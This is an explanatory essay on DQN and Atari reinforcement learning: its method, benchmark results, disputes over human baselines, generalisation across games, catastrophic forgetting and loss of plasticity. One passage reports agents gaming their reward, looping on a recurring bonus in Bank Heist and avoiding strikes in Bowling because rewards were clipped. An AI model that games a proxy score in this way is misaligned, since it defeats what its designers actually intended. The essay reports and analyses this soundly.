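# The limits of Atari-style game learning for human cognitive tasks

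## How Atari-style learning works and what it was taken to show

Atari-style learning trains a program to play a game without telling it how. The program starts from scratch, receives raw screen images and a score, tries actions in a simulated game, and gradually shifts towards the actions that raise the score. The same general algorithm is used for every game, with no knowledge of any particular game built in. The name comes from the Atari 2600, a 1977 home console whose games became a standard test for artificial intelligence in the 2010s. The best-known algorithm of this kind is the deep Q-network, or DQN, from DeepMind, a London company that Google bought in 2014. DeepMind published it first in a 2013 workshop paper and then, with results on 49 games, in the journal *Nature* in February 2015.

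DQN matched or beat a professional games tester on about half of those 49 games, and many people took it as a step towards general intelligence. Whether it was such a step depends on which human abilities the games exercise and which they leave out. Most of the method's limits follow from its design, so answering that question requires some detail about how it works.

### The learning loop

Reinforcement learning (RL) means learning by trial and error which actions lead to the most reward over time. The learner is called the agent, and whatever it acts on is called the environment. At each step, the agent receives an observation and picks an action. In an Atari game, the observation is a picture of the screen and the action is a joystick movement. The environment then returns the next observation and a reward, which is a single number. The policy is the rule that picks an action based on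 what the agent observes, and learning means changing the policy to get more reward.

The quantity to maximise is the return, the sum of all the rewards still to come, with later rewards usually counting for less. Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2013), in *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, the workshop paper that introduced DQN, write it as

$$R_t = \sum_{t'=t}^{T} \gamma^{\,t'-t}\, r_{t'}$$

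where $r_{t'}$ is the reward at step $t'$ and $T$ is the step at which the game ends. The discount factor $\gamma$ (gamma) is a number between 0 and 1. At 0 only the immediate reward would matter; close to 1, distant rewards count almost as much as near ones. The DQN of 2015 used 0.99.

Reward gives a learner little information. A teacher who corrects a pupil's move points out the better one, but a ten-point rise in the score doesn't show which of the last several hundred joystick movements produced it. In some games, an action's consequence comes thousands of steps later.

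### The Arcade Learning Environment

*The Arcade Learning Environment* (Bellemare, Naddaf and colleagues, 2012) introduced the common test for such agents, known as ALE. It is built on an emulator, a program that imitates the old console on a modern computer, and it turns each game into a standard RL task. Each observation is one frame, 160 pixels wide and 210 high, in a palette of 128 colours. There are 18 actions, because the joystick has nine positions (three on each of two axes) and the single button is either up or down. The reward is typically the change in the game's score from one frame to the next. An episode runs from a reset to the end of the game.

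The console drew 60 frames a second, while the emulator can run at up to 6,000, so an agent can play up to 100 minutes of a game in one minute. The emulator can also save the complete state of a game and restore it later, which no real-world task allows. The console has only 128 bytes of working memory, enough for a line or two of plain text.

Bellemare and colleagues wanted to test what they called "general competency". They argued that a handful of problems made by the researchers themselves was not enough, since a method can end up fitted to the problems its designers had in mind. They asked for tasks that are varied, interesting enough to represent situations an agent might meet in practice, and created by an independent party. Atari games qualified because commercial studios had written them to entertain people. The paper also recommended tuning a method on a few games and then running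 it on unseen ones. Its own learning agents, which relied on hand-designed picture features, beat trivial strategies such as random play on 40 of 55 games, though no single method did well on all the games.

### DQN step by step

DQN learns one function, $Q(s,a)$, which is the return to expect after taking action $a$ in situation $s$ and playing as well as possible from then on. To play optimally, an agent with the right values of $Q$ would only need to take the highest-valued action every time. A table could hold these values for a tiny game, but Atari produces far too many different screens, so DQN uses a neural network to estimate them. Training adjusts the network's weights, written $\theta$ (theta).

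The network's input is the last four frames, shrunk to 84 by 84 pixels and converted to greyscale. A stack of frames shows which way a ball is moving, which a single frame cannot. Convolutional layers scan the stack for small visual patterns anywhere on the screen, and a further layer combines the results. The network then outputs the predicted return of each joystick action the game uses (4 to 18 actions in the 2013 experiments), so one pass rates every action. The agent repeats its chosen action for four frames, which makes about 15 decisions per second of game time. In Space Invaders it repeats the action for only three frames, because the lasers were invisible at four.

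Training compares each prediction with a slightly better informed one from a step later. Suppose action $a_t$ in situation $s_t$ has brought reward $r_t$ and led to situation $s_{t+1}$. The Q-learning target is

$$y_t = r_t + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s_{t+1}, a'; \theta^-)$$

and the algorithm adjusts $\theta$ a little to shrink the squared difference between $y_t$ and $Q(s_t,a_t;\theta)$. When the game has just ended there is no next situation, and the target is simply $r_t$. With invented numbers: the network predicted 0.5 for moving the paddle left, the move earned 1 point, and the best action in the new situation has a predicted value of 2. The target is 1 + 0.99 × 2 = 2.98. The prediction was 2.48 too low, and the weights move so that it comes out higher next time.

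Each target contains real reward as well as the network's own guess, which keeps the learning from being circular. Over millions of updates, the value of a scoring moment spreads backwards to the moves that led up to it.

Earlier attempts to combine Q-learning with neural networks had sometimes made the value estimates grow without limit. DQN's main protection against this is experience replay. The agent stores its most recent million steps and trains on random batches of 32, whereas older methods trained on each step as it happened. Random sampling helps because successive frames are nearly identical. It also makes training depend less on the agent's current policy. Mnih and colleagues point out that an agent whose policy favours moving left would otherwise train mostly on the left of the screen. The 2015 version added a target network, a frozen copy of the main network with its own weights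 $\theta^-$, which supplies the estimate of future reward used in the training target. The algorithm updates this copy only every 10,000 steps, so the target doesn't shift every time the main network changes.

To discover good actions, the DQN agent ignores its predictions with probability $\epsilon$ (epsilon) and picks an action at random. In the 2013 experiments, $\epsilon$ started at 1, meaning purely random play, fell to 0.1 over the first million frames, and stayed there.

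Some games award points one at a time and others award thousands at once, so during training DQN counts every gain as +1 and every loss as −1. Mnih and colleagues admitted that this could hurt performance, because the agent cannot tell a large reward from a small one.

### The results of 2013 and 2015

In the 2013 paper, DQN outscored earlier learning methods on six of the seven games and an expert human on three: Breakout (168 points against 31), Enduro and Pong. It did badly on Q\*bert, Seaquest and Space Invaders, scoring 1,705 points in Seaquest against the expert's 28,010. Mnih and colleagues attributed these failures to the need for "a strategy that extends over long time scales".

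For the *Nature* paper the same group trained DQN on 49 games, for 200 million frames each. That is about 39 days of continuous play per game, and Daley and Amato (2021), in *Human-Level Control without Server-Grade Hardware*, put the total at 5.2 years. Raw scores from different games are not comparable, so the group reported a human-normalised score:

$$\frac{\text{agent score} - \text{random score}}{\text{human score} - \text{random score}}$$

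The scale sets random play at 0% and the human tester at 100%. In Breakout, random play averaged 1.7 points, the human tester 31.8 and DQN 401.2. DQN's margin over random play was 399.5 points and the human's was 30.1, so DQN's score on this scale is about 1,327%. The table shows Breakout and some other games, with the scores as Daley and Amato reprint them.

| Game | Random | Human tester | DQN | Human-normalised |
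|---|---|---|---|---|
| Video Pinball | 16,257 | 17,298 | 42,684 | 2,538.6% |
| Boxing | 0.1 | 4.3 | 71.8 | 1,707.1% |
| Breakout | 1.7 | 31.8 | 401.2 | 1,327.2% |
| Pong | −20.7 | 9.3 | 18.9 | 132.0% |
| Q\*bert | 163.9 | 13,455 | 10,596 | 78.5% |
| Seaquest | 68.4 | 20,182 | 5,286 | 25.9% |
| Ms. Pac-Man | 307.3 | 15,693 | 2,311 | 13.0% |
| Private Eye | 24.9 | 69,571 | 1,788 | 2.5% |
| Montezuma's Revenge | 0 | 4,367 | 0 | 0.0% |

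DQN beat the best earlier learning methods on 43 of the 49 games. It reached at least 75% of the human level, the paper's threshold for "human-level" play, on 29 games, and at least 100% on 23.

Some of the largest percentages are high mainly because the human baseline was low. In Video Pinball, the human tester scored barely above random play, so any competent result becomes a four-digit percentage. Chance also affected the scores. When Daley and Amato re-ran all 49 games with a faster version of the algorithm, they got 33 human-level scores, which supports the general finding. But scores on individual games changed a great deal. Frostbite rose from 6.2% to 59.5%, and Star Gunner fell from 598% to 126%. Both sets of results come from one training run per game.

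The score of zero in Montezuma's Revenge, a platform game of ladders and traps, later attracted the most attention. Bellemare and colleagues had already said in 2012 that games like it seemed to require high-level planning far beyond their general methods. In 2015, Vlad Mnih told the journalist Charles Choi that the system "learns essentially by pressing keys randomly" and working out when that leads to high scores. Choi adds in *Google AI Learns Classic Arcade Games From Scratch* that such button-mashing often fails in games that require sophisticated exploration or long-term planning.

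*From Pixels to Actions*, DeepMind's own announcement (Kumaran and Hassabis, 2015), describes how DQN learned in Breakout to dig a tunnel at one end of the brick wall so that the ball bounced around behind it and knocked out bricks from the back. Kumaran and Hassabis called the strategy "surprisingly far-sighted". That is a fair description of the result, but the agent earns points for every brick it removes while digging, so it never has to go long without reward before the tunnel is finished.

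### Which human?

What counts as "human-level" depends heavily on which human is used for comparison. Bellemare and colleagues had used a beginner as their human baseline, someone who had never played Atari and averaged 156 points in Seaquest. The *Nature* paper's professional tester averaged 20,182. DQN's score of 5,286 is more than thirty times the beginner's and about a quarter of the tester's.

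Even the tester's scores exist in more than one version. *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong* (2026) still takes its human scores from the DQN work, using the version DeepMind distributes with its software. It lists 12.1 for Boxing, where Daley and Amato list 4.3. Using 12.1 instead of 4.3 lowers DQN's Boxing result from 1,707% to about 598%. The human scores for Breakout hardly differ (30.5 against 31.8).

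The more serious complaint is that the human tester was not very good. Toromanoff, Wirbel and Moutarde (2019), in *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?*, collected the human world records for 58 Atari games. On the usual scale, where the tester's score is 100%, the median record was about 4,400%. They then set the world record at 100% instead and trained agents for 200 million frames under strict, uniform conditions. The best agent, an improved descendant of DQN called Rainbow-IQN, had a median score of 3.1% and beat the record in four games.

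Record holders are an odd standard for ordinary competence, because they may play for hours at a stretch and most people could not approach their scores. They are the right comparison for the word "superhuman", though, and headlines that said an agent played better than humans usually meant better than one tester. The tester's scores are still a sensible benchmark for a person with a couple of hours' practice. Agents kept improving against that benchmark, and in 2020 Agent57 beat the tester's scores on all 57 games of the enlarged set. *Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook on RL and games, credits this success to a controller that adapts the learning to each game.

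### The optimistic argument

Nobody in 2015 wrote out a proof that Atari led to general intelligence. The reasoning behind the excitement is easy enough to assemble from what people said, and it runs roughly like this:

1. One algorithm learned dozens of different games with no game-specific knowledge.
2. Those games are a fair sample of the demands that cognition makes.
3. What the algorithm still cannot do will yield to more of the same: larger networks, longer training, better exploration.
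4. So the approach extends to cognitive tasks in general.

Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's co-founder, told Choi that DQN was the first "single general-learning system" to master a wide range of tasks from experience. He contrasted it with Deep Blue, which played chess using knowledge that programmers and grandmasters had put in by hand. His colleague Koray Kavukcuoglu went further, saying DQN could "generalize to any sequential decision-making". Kumaran and Hassabis wrote of a "general purpose learning agent" and hoped for uses in climate science, physics, medicine and genomics. "Reward is enough", a later paper by DeepMind researchers, defended a broader version of the idea.

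In Popular Science's *Google’s New AI Plays Atari Games As Well As You Can*, Hassabis called the result the "first significant rung of the ladder" and put general-purpose machines "many decades off". He was optimistic in treating Atari play as a step toward such machines, but he did not claim that the problem was solved.

Some researchers raised doubts the same week. Toby Walsh, an AI researcher in Australia, thought deep learning suited to "low-level tasks that we do without much thinking", such as recognising a cat or playing an arcade game. In *Google's Artificial Intelligence Masters Classic Atari Video Games*, Walsh (2015) found its prospects "much less clear" for proving theorems or scheduling an airline's planes. His criticism covered deep learning as a whole, not just learning from pixels and a score, so if another deep-learning method later succeeded at such tasks, that would be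 evidence against his view but not evidence for the Atari approach. Ben Goertzel, who works on artificial general intelligence, objected to the games themselves. In *Google DeepMind’s new Video Game AI* he called them "very constrained domains", which a system can handle while ignoring most of what an agent in the real world has to attend to. He wrote that the real test would be new domains, and DeepMind had shown only new games within one domain.

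On the evidence available at the time, the best-supported part of the argument is that one algorithm learned many games. In the early 1990s, a program called TD-Gammon used RL to learn backgammon to a superhuman level. Attempts to do the same in chess, Go and checkers were disappointing, and many concluded that backgammon was a special case. DQN's results across 49 games answered that worry, because they could not be attributed to the peculiarities of a single game.

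The claim of "no game-specific knowledge" is slightly overstated. The training procedure ended an episode whenever the agent lost a life, and offered only the joystick actions that had an effect in the game at hand. Both rely on facts about particular games. Some built-in knowledge also suits Atari games as a group. In *State of the Art Control of Atari Games Using Shallow Reinforcement Learning*, Liang, Machado and colleagues (2015) examined how much of DQN's success came from assumptions built into its network's design. They wrote simple features with the same assumptions, used them with a plain linear learner, and got results competitive with DQN's. This partly supports Goertzel's suspicion that a system can favor no particular game and still be suited to "games of this type".

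The claim that the games sample cognition is much weaker. Bellemare and colleagues drew 50 test games at random from 123 that had a single-player mode, ran in the emulator and met a few other conditions. That supports conclusions about Atari games rather than about cognition. The games include shooters, mazes and sports titles, and an agent that copes with this variety has shown some breadth. But every game fits on a cartridge of a few kilobytes, and Bellemare and colleagues chose the console partly because its hardware "limits the possible complexity of games". The sample therefore could not include skills that no designer could fit into an Atari cartridge, such as holding a conversation.

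Continuing to develop the same approach has worked within Atari, as the progress from DQN to Agent57 shows. Outside Atari, its success depends on whether other tasks provide what the algorithm relies on.

### What the method assumes

Atari-style learning relies on a number of conditions that ALE meets so smoothly that they are easy to miss.

Atari-style learning needs a score. For each game, someone had to write code that finds the score and reports its changes, and the agent tries to increase that number, whatever the game's designers intended. In *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment*, a review of the field's methods by several of ALE's creators, Machado, Bellemare and colleagues (2017) warn that a high score is not necessarily a sign of progress in AI, since an agent can get stuck in a loop of small rewards and ignore the main goal. Toromanoff and colleagues saw this in Bank Heist,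 where the agent found a bonus that reappeared on every change of level and spent its training collecting it repeatedly. In Bowling, the problem was that every gain counted as +1. A perfect run of strikes earns one large reward, which the agent registered as 1, so it learned to avoid strikes and knock the pins down one by one.

Atari-style learning needs a fast simulator that restarts on command. DQN's 39 days of play per game were practical because the emulator runs up to a hundred times faster than the console and losing does no harm. Trials with a robot arm or a patient can't be sped up this way, and mistakes can cause damage or injury.

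DQN needs a small, fixed set of actions because it has one output for each action and compares them all at every step. This is practical for Atari's 18 actions, but a network of this design could not choose among English sentences of even ten words, since it would need an output for each possible sentence.

DQN chooses each action from four pictures of the screen. Because each action lasts four frames, the pictures cover about a quarter of a second. That is enough to tell where a ball is heading, but the policy cannot take into account anything that left the screen before the first picture.

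Finally, the agent faces the same task in testing as in training. The original ALE games also had no randomness, so the same actions from the same start always led to the same result. Machado and colleagues point out that an agent could therefore score well by memorising a sequence of button presses, without reacting to the screen. Their remedy, "sticky actions", makes the emulator sometimes repeat the previous action instead of taking the one the agent chose. Toromanoff and colleagues re-tested Rainbow, a combination of DQN with six improvements, with sticky actions, with all 18 actions available and without the signal for a lost life. Its median on the world-record scale fell from 4.20% to 2.61%, a drop nearly as large as Rainbow's whole gain over DQN under equal conditions.

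DQN's scores also depended on where each game started. The evaluation in *Nature* began each game at its normal opening, after a few idle moves. *Massively Parallel Methods for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2015) compares this with starting from positions that a human player had reached. With the human starts, DQN's human-normalised score fell from 42.7% to 7.1% in Alien and from 70% to slightly below random play in Asterix, but rose from 246% to 685% in Assault. So DQN had learned more than a fixed routine, at least in some games, but its skill in others depended on being in situations that its own play had led to.

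### Three kinds of limit

When Atari-style learning fails at a human task, the cause can be one of three things, and they call for different remedies.

Missing information is a limit when the screen and the score do not contain what the task requires. An agent could play every possible game of Pong and never come across the Portuguese word for "ball". Longer training and more computing power do not help, because the information has to come from somewhere else.

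A different kind of limit arises when the method could learn a task in principle but would need an impractical amount of experience. Montezuma's Revenge seems to be an example. A lucky enough run of random movements would score points, but the number of possible runs grows very quickly with their length. Bellemare and colleagues calculated that checking every sequence of joystick actions for a single second of play would take about 10^75 steps of simulation. Learning agents don't search exhaustively, but one that has not yet found a reward has little except luck to guide it. Faster hardware makes this limit less severe, as does a better algorithm or a useful prior, meaning something the learner knows or assumes before it starts.

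A broken assumption is a limit that arises because the task lacks something the method needs, such as a score, a simulator or restarts. The first step is to supply a substitute, such as a model of human approval in place of a score. The agent's performance depends on how good that substitute is.

A single task can run into all of these problems. Kumaran and Hassabis, describing what their technology might lead to, imagined a user asking the Google app to "plan me a great backpacking trip through Europe". The agent would need information that is not in the pixels of any game, such as train timetables and the traveller's dislike of crowds. Two assumptions also fail, because no on-screen score rises when a plan is good and the traveller cannot restart a spoiled trip. Even with a simulator of European travel that scored satisfaction, an agent that began by booking trains at random might need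 millions of simulated trips before one went well.

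## A general learning method is not a general player

The *Nature* paper used one algorithm, DQN, to train 49 separate networks, one per game. Each network started from random weights and could play only the game it was trained on. Nothing the Breakout network learned about bats and balls carried over to the Pong network, which had to learn from scratch to avoid missing the ball. The training procedure could fairly be called general, but DeepMind did not build a single program that could play all 49 games.

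The word runs together at least four claims:

- One algorithm can learn many games, with a fresh network for each.
- One trained network can play many games.
- A trained network can play a game it has never encountered.
- A network can go on learning new games without losing the old ones.

A machine with one of these abilities may not have the others, so each claim needs its own experiment. It is easy to assume otherwise because people have all of these abilities in a single brain.

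### A fresh network for every game

DQN's results support only the claim about the algorithm, as do those of most later agents in its line, which also trained from scratch for each game. Luo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AI for Games in the Foundation Model Era*, make the same point about DreamerV3, an agent that learns a world model (a predictor of what each action leads to) and practises inside it. One set of training settings worked on more than 150 tasks, but DreamerV3 learned separate models and policies for them.

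General game playing, an older line of research that began after Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov at chess, had a different standard. Its competitions give a program the rules of an unfamiliar game in a formal language and require it to play. *Learning to Play* counts AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that mastered chess, shogi and Go by self-play, as less general than these programs. People designed AlphaZero's input and output layers by hand, whereas a general game player generates its own from the rules. DQN needed almost no such design work, because every Atari game uses the same screen and joystick.

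### One network, many games

When one network learns several games at once, training on each game adjusts the same weights, and games with large or frequent rewards have the most influence because they produce larger prediction errors. In *Multi-task Deep Reinforcement Learning with PopArt*, Hessel and colleagues (2018) reduced this imbalance by rescaling each game's training targets to a similar size. Their single network learned 57 Atari games together, and its median score passed the human level. So Atari-style learning can produce one player of many games, at least when the network trains on all of them together.

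Much of the later work trained networks to imitate recorded play instead. Gato, a DeepMind network with 1.2 billion weights, is the best-known example. Reed and colleagues trained it on data from 604 tasks, including playing Atari games, captioning pictures and stacking blocks with a robot arm (*A Generalist Agent*, 2022). For the simulated tasks, the recordings came mostly from specialist agents that had each learned one task by RL. Gato learned to predict what came next in the recordings. It reached at least half the expert's score on more than 450 tasks, and an average human score or better on 23 Atari games.

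*Multi-Game Decision Transformers* (Lee et al., 2022) trained a network only on Atari games. The network read a sequence of past observations, actions and rewards, together with the return still to come, and learned to predict the next action. Its training data were recordings of DQN agents at every stage of training, so they included both clumsy and skilled play. At test time, the network predicted actions associated with a high return. On the 41 training games, the largest version averaged about 126% on the human-normalised scale, excluding the top and bottom quarters of the results.

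Both networks play many games, but they discovered very little for themselves. RL agents had explored the games one at a time, and imitation then combined their results in a single network. Luo and colleagues observe that asking for a high return selects behaviour already present in the data and "cannot supply missing exploration".

*NitroGen* (Magne, Awadalla and colleagues, 2026) used recordings of people instead. Some players who post videos online add a small picture of their controller that lights up as they press the buttons. The team collected 71,000 hours of these videos and trained a separate network to read the button presses, which it did correctly in about 96% of frames. After they discarded stretches in which the player did little, 40,000 hours from more than 1,000 games remained. NitroGen learns by copying these players, without using a score. It takes one image of the screen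 and outputs the next 16 steps of controller input.

Magne and colleagues tested NitroGen on 30 tasks from ten commercial games, with five attempts per task, and reported "non-trivial" success rates without training it for any particular game. It did about as well on levels that the game generates afresh each time as on fixed levels that it might have memorised, which is reasonable evidence that it had learned more than the routes in its training videos. They acknowledge that it cannot plan over long horizons or follow instructions, and that its training data leans heavily towards action games.

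### A game the network has never played

To test NitroGen on a new game, the team left one game out of the training videos, trained on the rest, and then trained further on recordings of the missing game. They compared the result with an identical network trained on the game from scratch with the same data and computing budget. The pretrained network completed 10% more tasks on average in a roguelike (a game of randomly generated dungeons) and 25% more in a 3D action role-playing game.

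The advantage depended on the kind of task. With 30 hours of recordings from the role-playing game, pretraining improved success by 52% in combat and 25% in navigation, but by only 5% on tasks that used mechanics specific to the game. These are relative gains, so a 52% improvement would raise a 40% success rate to about 61%. Because the network had seen 30 hours of recordings from the game, the paper's summary overstates the result by describing it as transfer to "unseen games". The experiment supports the narrower claim that pretraining makes a new game easier to learn, mostly in the parts that resemble other games.

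The Atari results also involved extra training. Lee and colleagues held back five games, including Pong and Space Invaders, then trained their network further on a modest amount of data from each one, a step called fine-tuning. The network learned these games better than networks without the pretraining. But when Reed and colleagues held back the Atari game Boxing from Gato's training, pretraining on the other tasks brought no benefit over starting from scratch. They suspected that Boxing looked too different from the rest of the data.

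In a larger study, *Scaling in Games*, Zhang and colleagues (2026) further trained pretrained models on gameplay in 120 configurations, varying the amount of data, the diversity of the game worlds and the size of the model. According to Luo and colleagues' summary, more data improved play in the training worlds, while greater diversity improved play in related worlds but did little for distant ones. The gains spread widely early in training, but later gains were limited to the training worlds and closely related ones.

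Luo and colleagues read this as a difference between skill with the interface and knowledge of a world. Turning the camera with a mouse works much the same way in hundreds of games, so an agent has to learn it only once, but knowing which doors a red key opens doesn't help in a game without keys. If they are right, an agent can look very general in its first minute with a new game and still have to learn nearly everything that matters.

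*From Game Generation to Game Playing* (2026) reports a more severe form of this limit. Seven versions of a four-billion-weight model were trained, one on each combination of three skills: combat, crossing terrain, and dodging. Each version was then tested on three other games, one per skill. Models without combat training scored zero in the shooting game, and models without the matching skill stayed near random play in the other two. Training on an extra skill could also hurt performance. Models that had practised crossing terrain kept running forward in the survival game and fell sooner.

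World models show a similar pattern. In *How Many Exposures Does a World Model Need?* (2026), models pretrained on up to 20 games predicted at most 3% of frames exactly in games they had not seen. After training on 1,000 steps of human play in the new games, the model pretrained on 20 games reached 35.3%, compared with 26.8% for the model pretrained on two. Broader pretraining helped only after the models began training on the new games. The study tested prediction rather than play, and used only five held-out games and one pretraining run.

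### Can any system pick up an arbitrary new game?

Julian Togelius, a games researcher at New York University, and his colleagues argued in a 2026 paper that no existing system is a general game player. Popular Science's *Humans can still beat AI at video games* reports that their proposed test requires a system to play any of the top 100 games on Steam or the iOS App Store after only as much practice as a human would need. They call this a challenge "we are nowhere near solving and not even seriously attempting". They predict "almost certain failure" for a large language model playing a game it has not seen.

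NYU Tandon's *Why AI Still Can't Beat a New Video Game* explains why three kinds of AI have trouble with unfamiliar games. RL agents become experts in the exact situations they trained on. Programs that plan ahead, as in chess, need a fast and accurate simulator, which most modern games don't provide. Language models are trained on a lot of text about games but have little experience of acting in them, and their successes often depend on software that people wrote for the particular game.

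*AI GameStore* (2026) proposes a similar comparison between a machine and a typical person given the same amount of play. Its first trial used 100 newly generated games based on games in the app-store and Steam charts. Seven leading vision-language models played short episodes, and the best scored less than 10% of the human average on most games. This result supports Togelius, at least for the models of early 2026.

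Later results count against the strongest form of his claim. "Almost certain failure" no longer describes how the best systems do on new games like those in ARC-AGI-3, a set of small puzzle games that come without instructions. When Push to Talk's *To Prove We Haven't Reached AGI* described the test, no model from a major laboratory scored even 1%. In September 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, reported 62.7% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on its standard set-up. Luo and colleagues report that a system called Twin, which writes a program to imitate each game and then uses that program to plan its moves, solved 179 of 183 levels.

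However, these are compact games with simple graphics and no time pressure, while a commercial game can demand tens of hours of fast play. Browser games fall in between, and the results are mixed. Luo and colleagues trained a small model on the play of rule-based players in two or three games, then tested it on unfamiliar ones. In its two target games, it completed the first task in 26 and 24 of 30 runs. No method completed the second task, which needed more steps than the test allowed. Google DeepMind's SIMA 2 can also act in some 3D games outside its training. None of these systems has come close to passing the test with the top 100 games, so the broader version of Togelius's claim still stands.

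### Why a new game erases an old one

Fine-tuning usually makes a network quickly forget the games it had already learned, an effect that none of these comparisons measured. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* explains that a network stores what it has learned across all its weights, so new training overwrites old knowledge. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting and first noticed it in small networks more than 35 years ago.

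Suppose a network has learned Pong and now trains on Breakout. At every step, the algorithm moves each weight in whichever direction reduces the error on Breakout. Some of those weights also helped track the ball in Pong, so changing them can make the network's Pong predictions worse. Because the training data contains no Pong frames, the algorithm doesn't detect those errors or correct the weights.

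DQN's experience replay protects against forgetting only within a single game. If the agent switched to another game, new frames would replace every frame of the old one in memory after about 18.5 hours of play. Storing all frames permanently and mixing old games with new ones during training would help, and the multi-game networks do something close to that. But the agent would then have to practise on an ever-larger collection of recordings.

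Kirkpatrick and colleagues (2017), in *Overcoming Catastrophic Forgetting in Neural Networks*, tried to protect the important weights directly. Their method, elastic weight consolidation, adds a penalty to the training error. After the network has learned game A, training on game B minimises

$$L(\theta) = L_B(\theta) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_i F_i\,(\theta_i - \theta^*_{A,i})^2$$

where $L_B$ is the ordinary error on game B and $\theta^*_{A,i}$ is the value that weight $i$ had at the end of game A. The number $F_i$ estimates how much the network's behaviour in game A depends on that weight, and $\lambda$ (lambda) sets how strongly to protect old knowledge. With invented numbers, let $\lambda$ be 2 and move two weights by 0.5 each. If one has an importance of 10, moving it adds 2.5 to the error. If the other has an importance of 0.1, moving it adds only 0.025. Training therefore leaves the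 first weight nearly alone and makes its changes in the second.

The team tested this on sets of ten Atari games that DQN could already play at human level. The agent played the games in sequence and returned to each several times. Each game could contribute at most 1 to the total score, so perfect retention would give 10. An ordinary DQN never scored much above 1, which means it was good at about one game at a time. With the penalty, a single network became competent at several games together, though it still scored lower than ten separate networks. It also relied on additions such as a module that identified the current game and a few weights reserved for each game.

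So a single network doesn't have to forget old games when it learns new ones. Elastic weight consolidation reduces forgetting, but it makes every protected weight harder to change for new games, and a long enough series of games would leave the network little capacity to learn more.

### Why a network can stop learning

Long training on changing tasks can cause a network not only to forget old skills but also to become worse at learning new ones, which researchers call loss of plasticity. An affected network may learn its tenth game more slowly than a newly initialised network would.

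One cause is that units in the network can stop learning. A common type of unit adds up its weighted inputs and outputs the total if it is positive, or zero otherwise. If training makes the total negative for every input, the unit always outputs zero. Small changes to its incoming weights then don't affect the error, so the training algorithm stops adjusting them. As more units get stuck this way, the network has fewer to learn with. Weights can also grow so large that ordinary adjustments hardly affect them.

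*Loss of Plasticity in Continual Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Abbas et al., 2023) describes experiments in which agents of the DQN family cycled through sequences of Atari games for up to 50 days and two billion steps. The agents became progressively worse at learning, even in games they had learned well before. Fewer units in their networks were active, and the signals that adjust the weights had shrunk. Learning improved when the team changed each unit to pass on both the positive and the negative part of its summed input, so that some signal always got through.

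Dohare and colleagues (2024) made the case more broadly in *Loss of Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning*, published in *Nature*. In one experiment, a network learned to tell two kinds of picture apart, then another two, and so on through thousands of pairs. Its accuracy fell from about 89% on early pairs to about 77% by the two-thousandth, roughly the accuracy of a network without hidden layers. In another experiment, a simulated four-legged robot had to keep walking as the floor's friction changed from time to time, and standard RL's performance also declined.

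Their remedy, continual backpropagation, adds one step to ordinary training. The algorithm keeps a running estimate of how much each unit contributes to the network's output and periodically replaces a few of the least useful units with new ones that have random incoming weights. The new units' outgoing weights start at zero, so they don't disturb what the network already does, and they can't be replaced for a while, which gives them time to become useful. The method maintained the network's ability to learn in the picture experiment and helped a great deal in the robot one. Richard Sutton, who co-wrote the standard textbook on RL and worked on the paper, explains the reasoning in Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, a 2026 podcast interview. He says ordinary training has random weights only at the beginning, and the variety they provide gets used up.

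Both kinds of damage went unnoticed in the original DQN results because each game had its own network and DQN had a replay memory. In their slides *Maintaining Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning*, Sutton and Dohare treat such memories as "an acknowledgement" that deep learning doesn't work for continual learning. That is a harsh verdict on a technique that made DQN possible, but the memory does work around the problem without changing the network's learning rule.

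### Atari games in sequence, on a real console

John Carmack, the programmer behind *Doom* and *Quake*, took up the problem at Keen Technologies, his artificial general intelligence company. In a talk in Edmonton in May 2025, he argued that researchers could still learn plenty from Atari once they stopped giving each game its own network and unlimited time. He proposed a test in which one agent plays a series of games and then repeats the series, so that both forgetting and slower learning would affect its score. He said existing methods handle this badly.

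Keen also moved the task out of the emulator. A camera filmed the screen of a physical console, and motors moved a real joystick. The software had to learn while the game ran and could not pause it or speed it up. An emulator normally waits for the agent's decision, but here each move took effect only after a delay. Reading the score from the camera image was also difficult, whereas ALE provides it directly.

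The set-up was more a demonstration and a challenge to other researchers than a controlled experiment, but later measurements confirm that pausing a game while the agent computes affects its score. Luo and colleagues cite a comparison of agents on four game benchmarks, with and without such pauses. Without them, the average score of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol dropped by 34.5 points to 17.6. A much smaller model trained on gameplay lost 4.4 points and ended higher, at 29.5.

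### The big-world argument

Sutton and his former student Khurram Javed both worked at Keen. In July 2026, Constantin's *Richard Sutton leaves Carmack to start his own AI lab* reported that Sutton was leaving to build an AI that learns in real time. According to The Indian Express' *Turing Award winner Richard Sutton’s new venture*, he and Javed founded Oak Lab in Toronto because they wanted to take "a slightly different path" and rethink deep learning entirely.

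Their case for continual learning rests on what they call the big world hypothesis, which holds that the world is vastly more complex than any agent, partly because it contains other agents who are just as complex. Any agent's knowledge must therefore be a rough approximation. An agent makes the best use of its limited capacity by approximating the part of the world it is in now. It has to keep learning so that it can revise this approximation when it moves or the world changes.

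Sutton says in the Sequoia Capital interview that forgetting is "totally curable". He would first give every weight its own step size, which sets how far the weight moves in response to an error. The system would learn these step sizes along with the weights, so that most weights barely moved and a new example changed only the relevant ones. He would also keep introducing new random units, as in continual backpropagation. Amii's *The OaK Architecture* (2025) outlines a full agent based on these ideas, in which every component keeps learning.

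They are more confident than their evidence justifies. The *Nature* experiments tested whether a network could still learn new tasks, not whether it remembered old ones, so they support continual backpropagation as a remedy for loss of plasticity but don't show whether it prevents forgetting. The interview gives an argument and a plan for learned step sizes but no results. Javed also says that adding the algorithms to an existing model wouldn't be enough, because the model would have to learn from scratch with them. He expects performance to get worse before it gets better.

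Others think continual learning may be an easier problem, or may not need solving. Transformer reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said it might not be "as difficult as it seems", and that his colleague Sholto Douglas predicted a satisfying solution in 2026. *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* describes the possibility that a model able to keep six months of experience in its context, the text available to it as it works, might never need to change its weights. Chan, in *In-context learning can mitigate catastrophic forgetting*, suggests combining learning from context with weight changes, since a model that can tell from context which task it faces could direct those changes more precisely.

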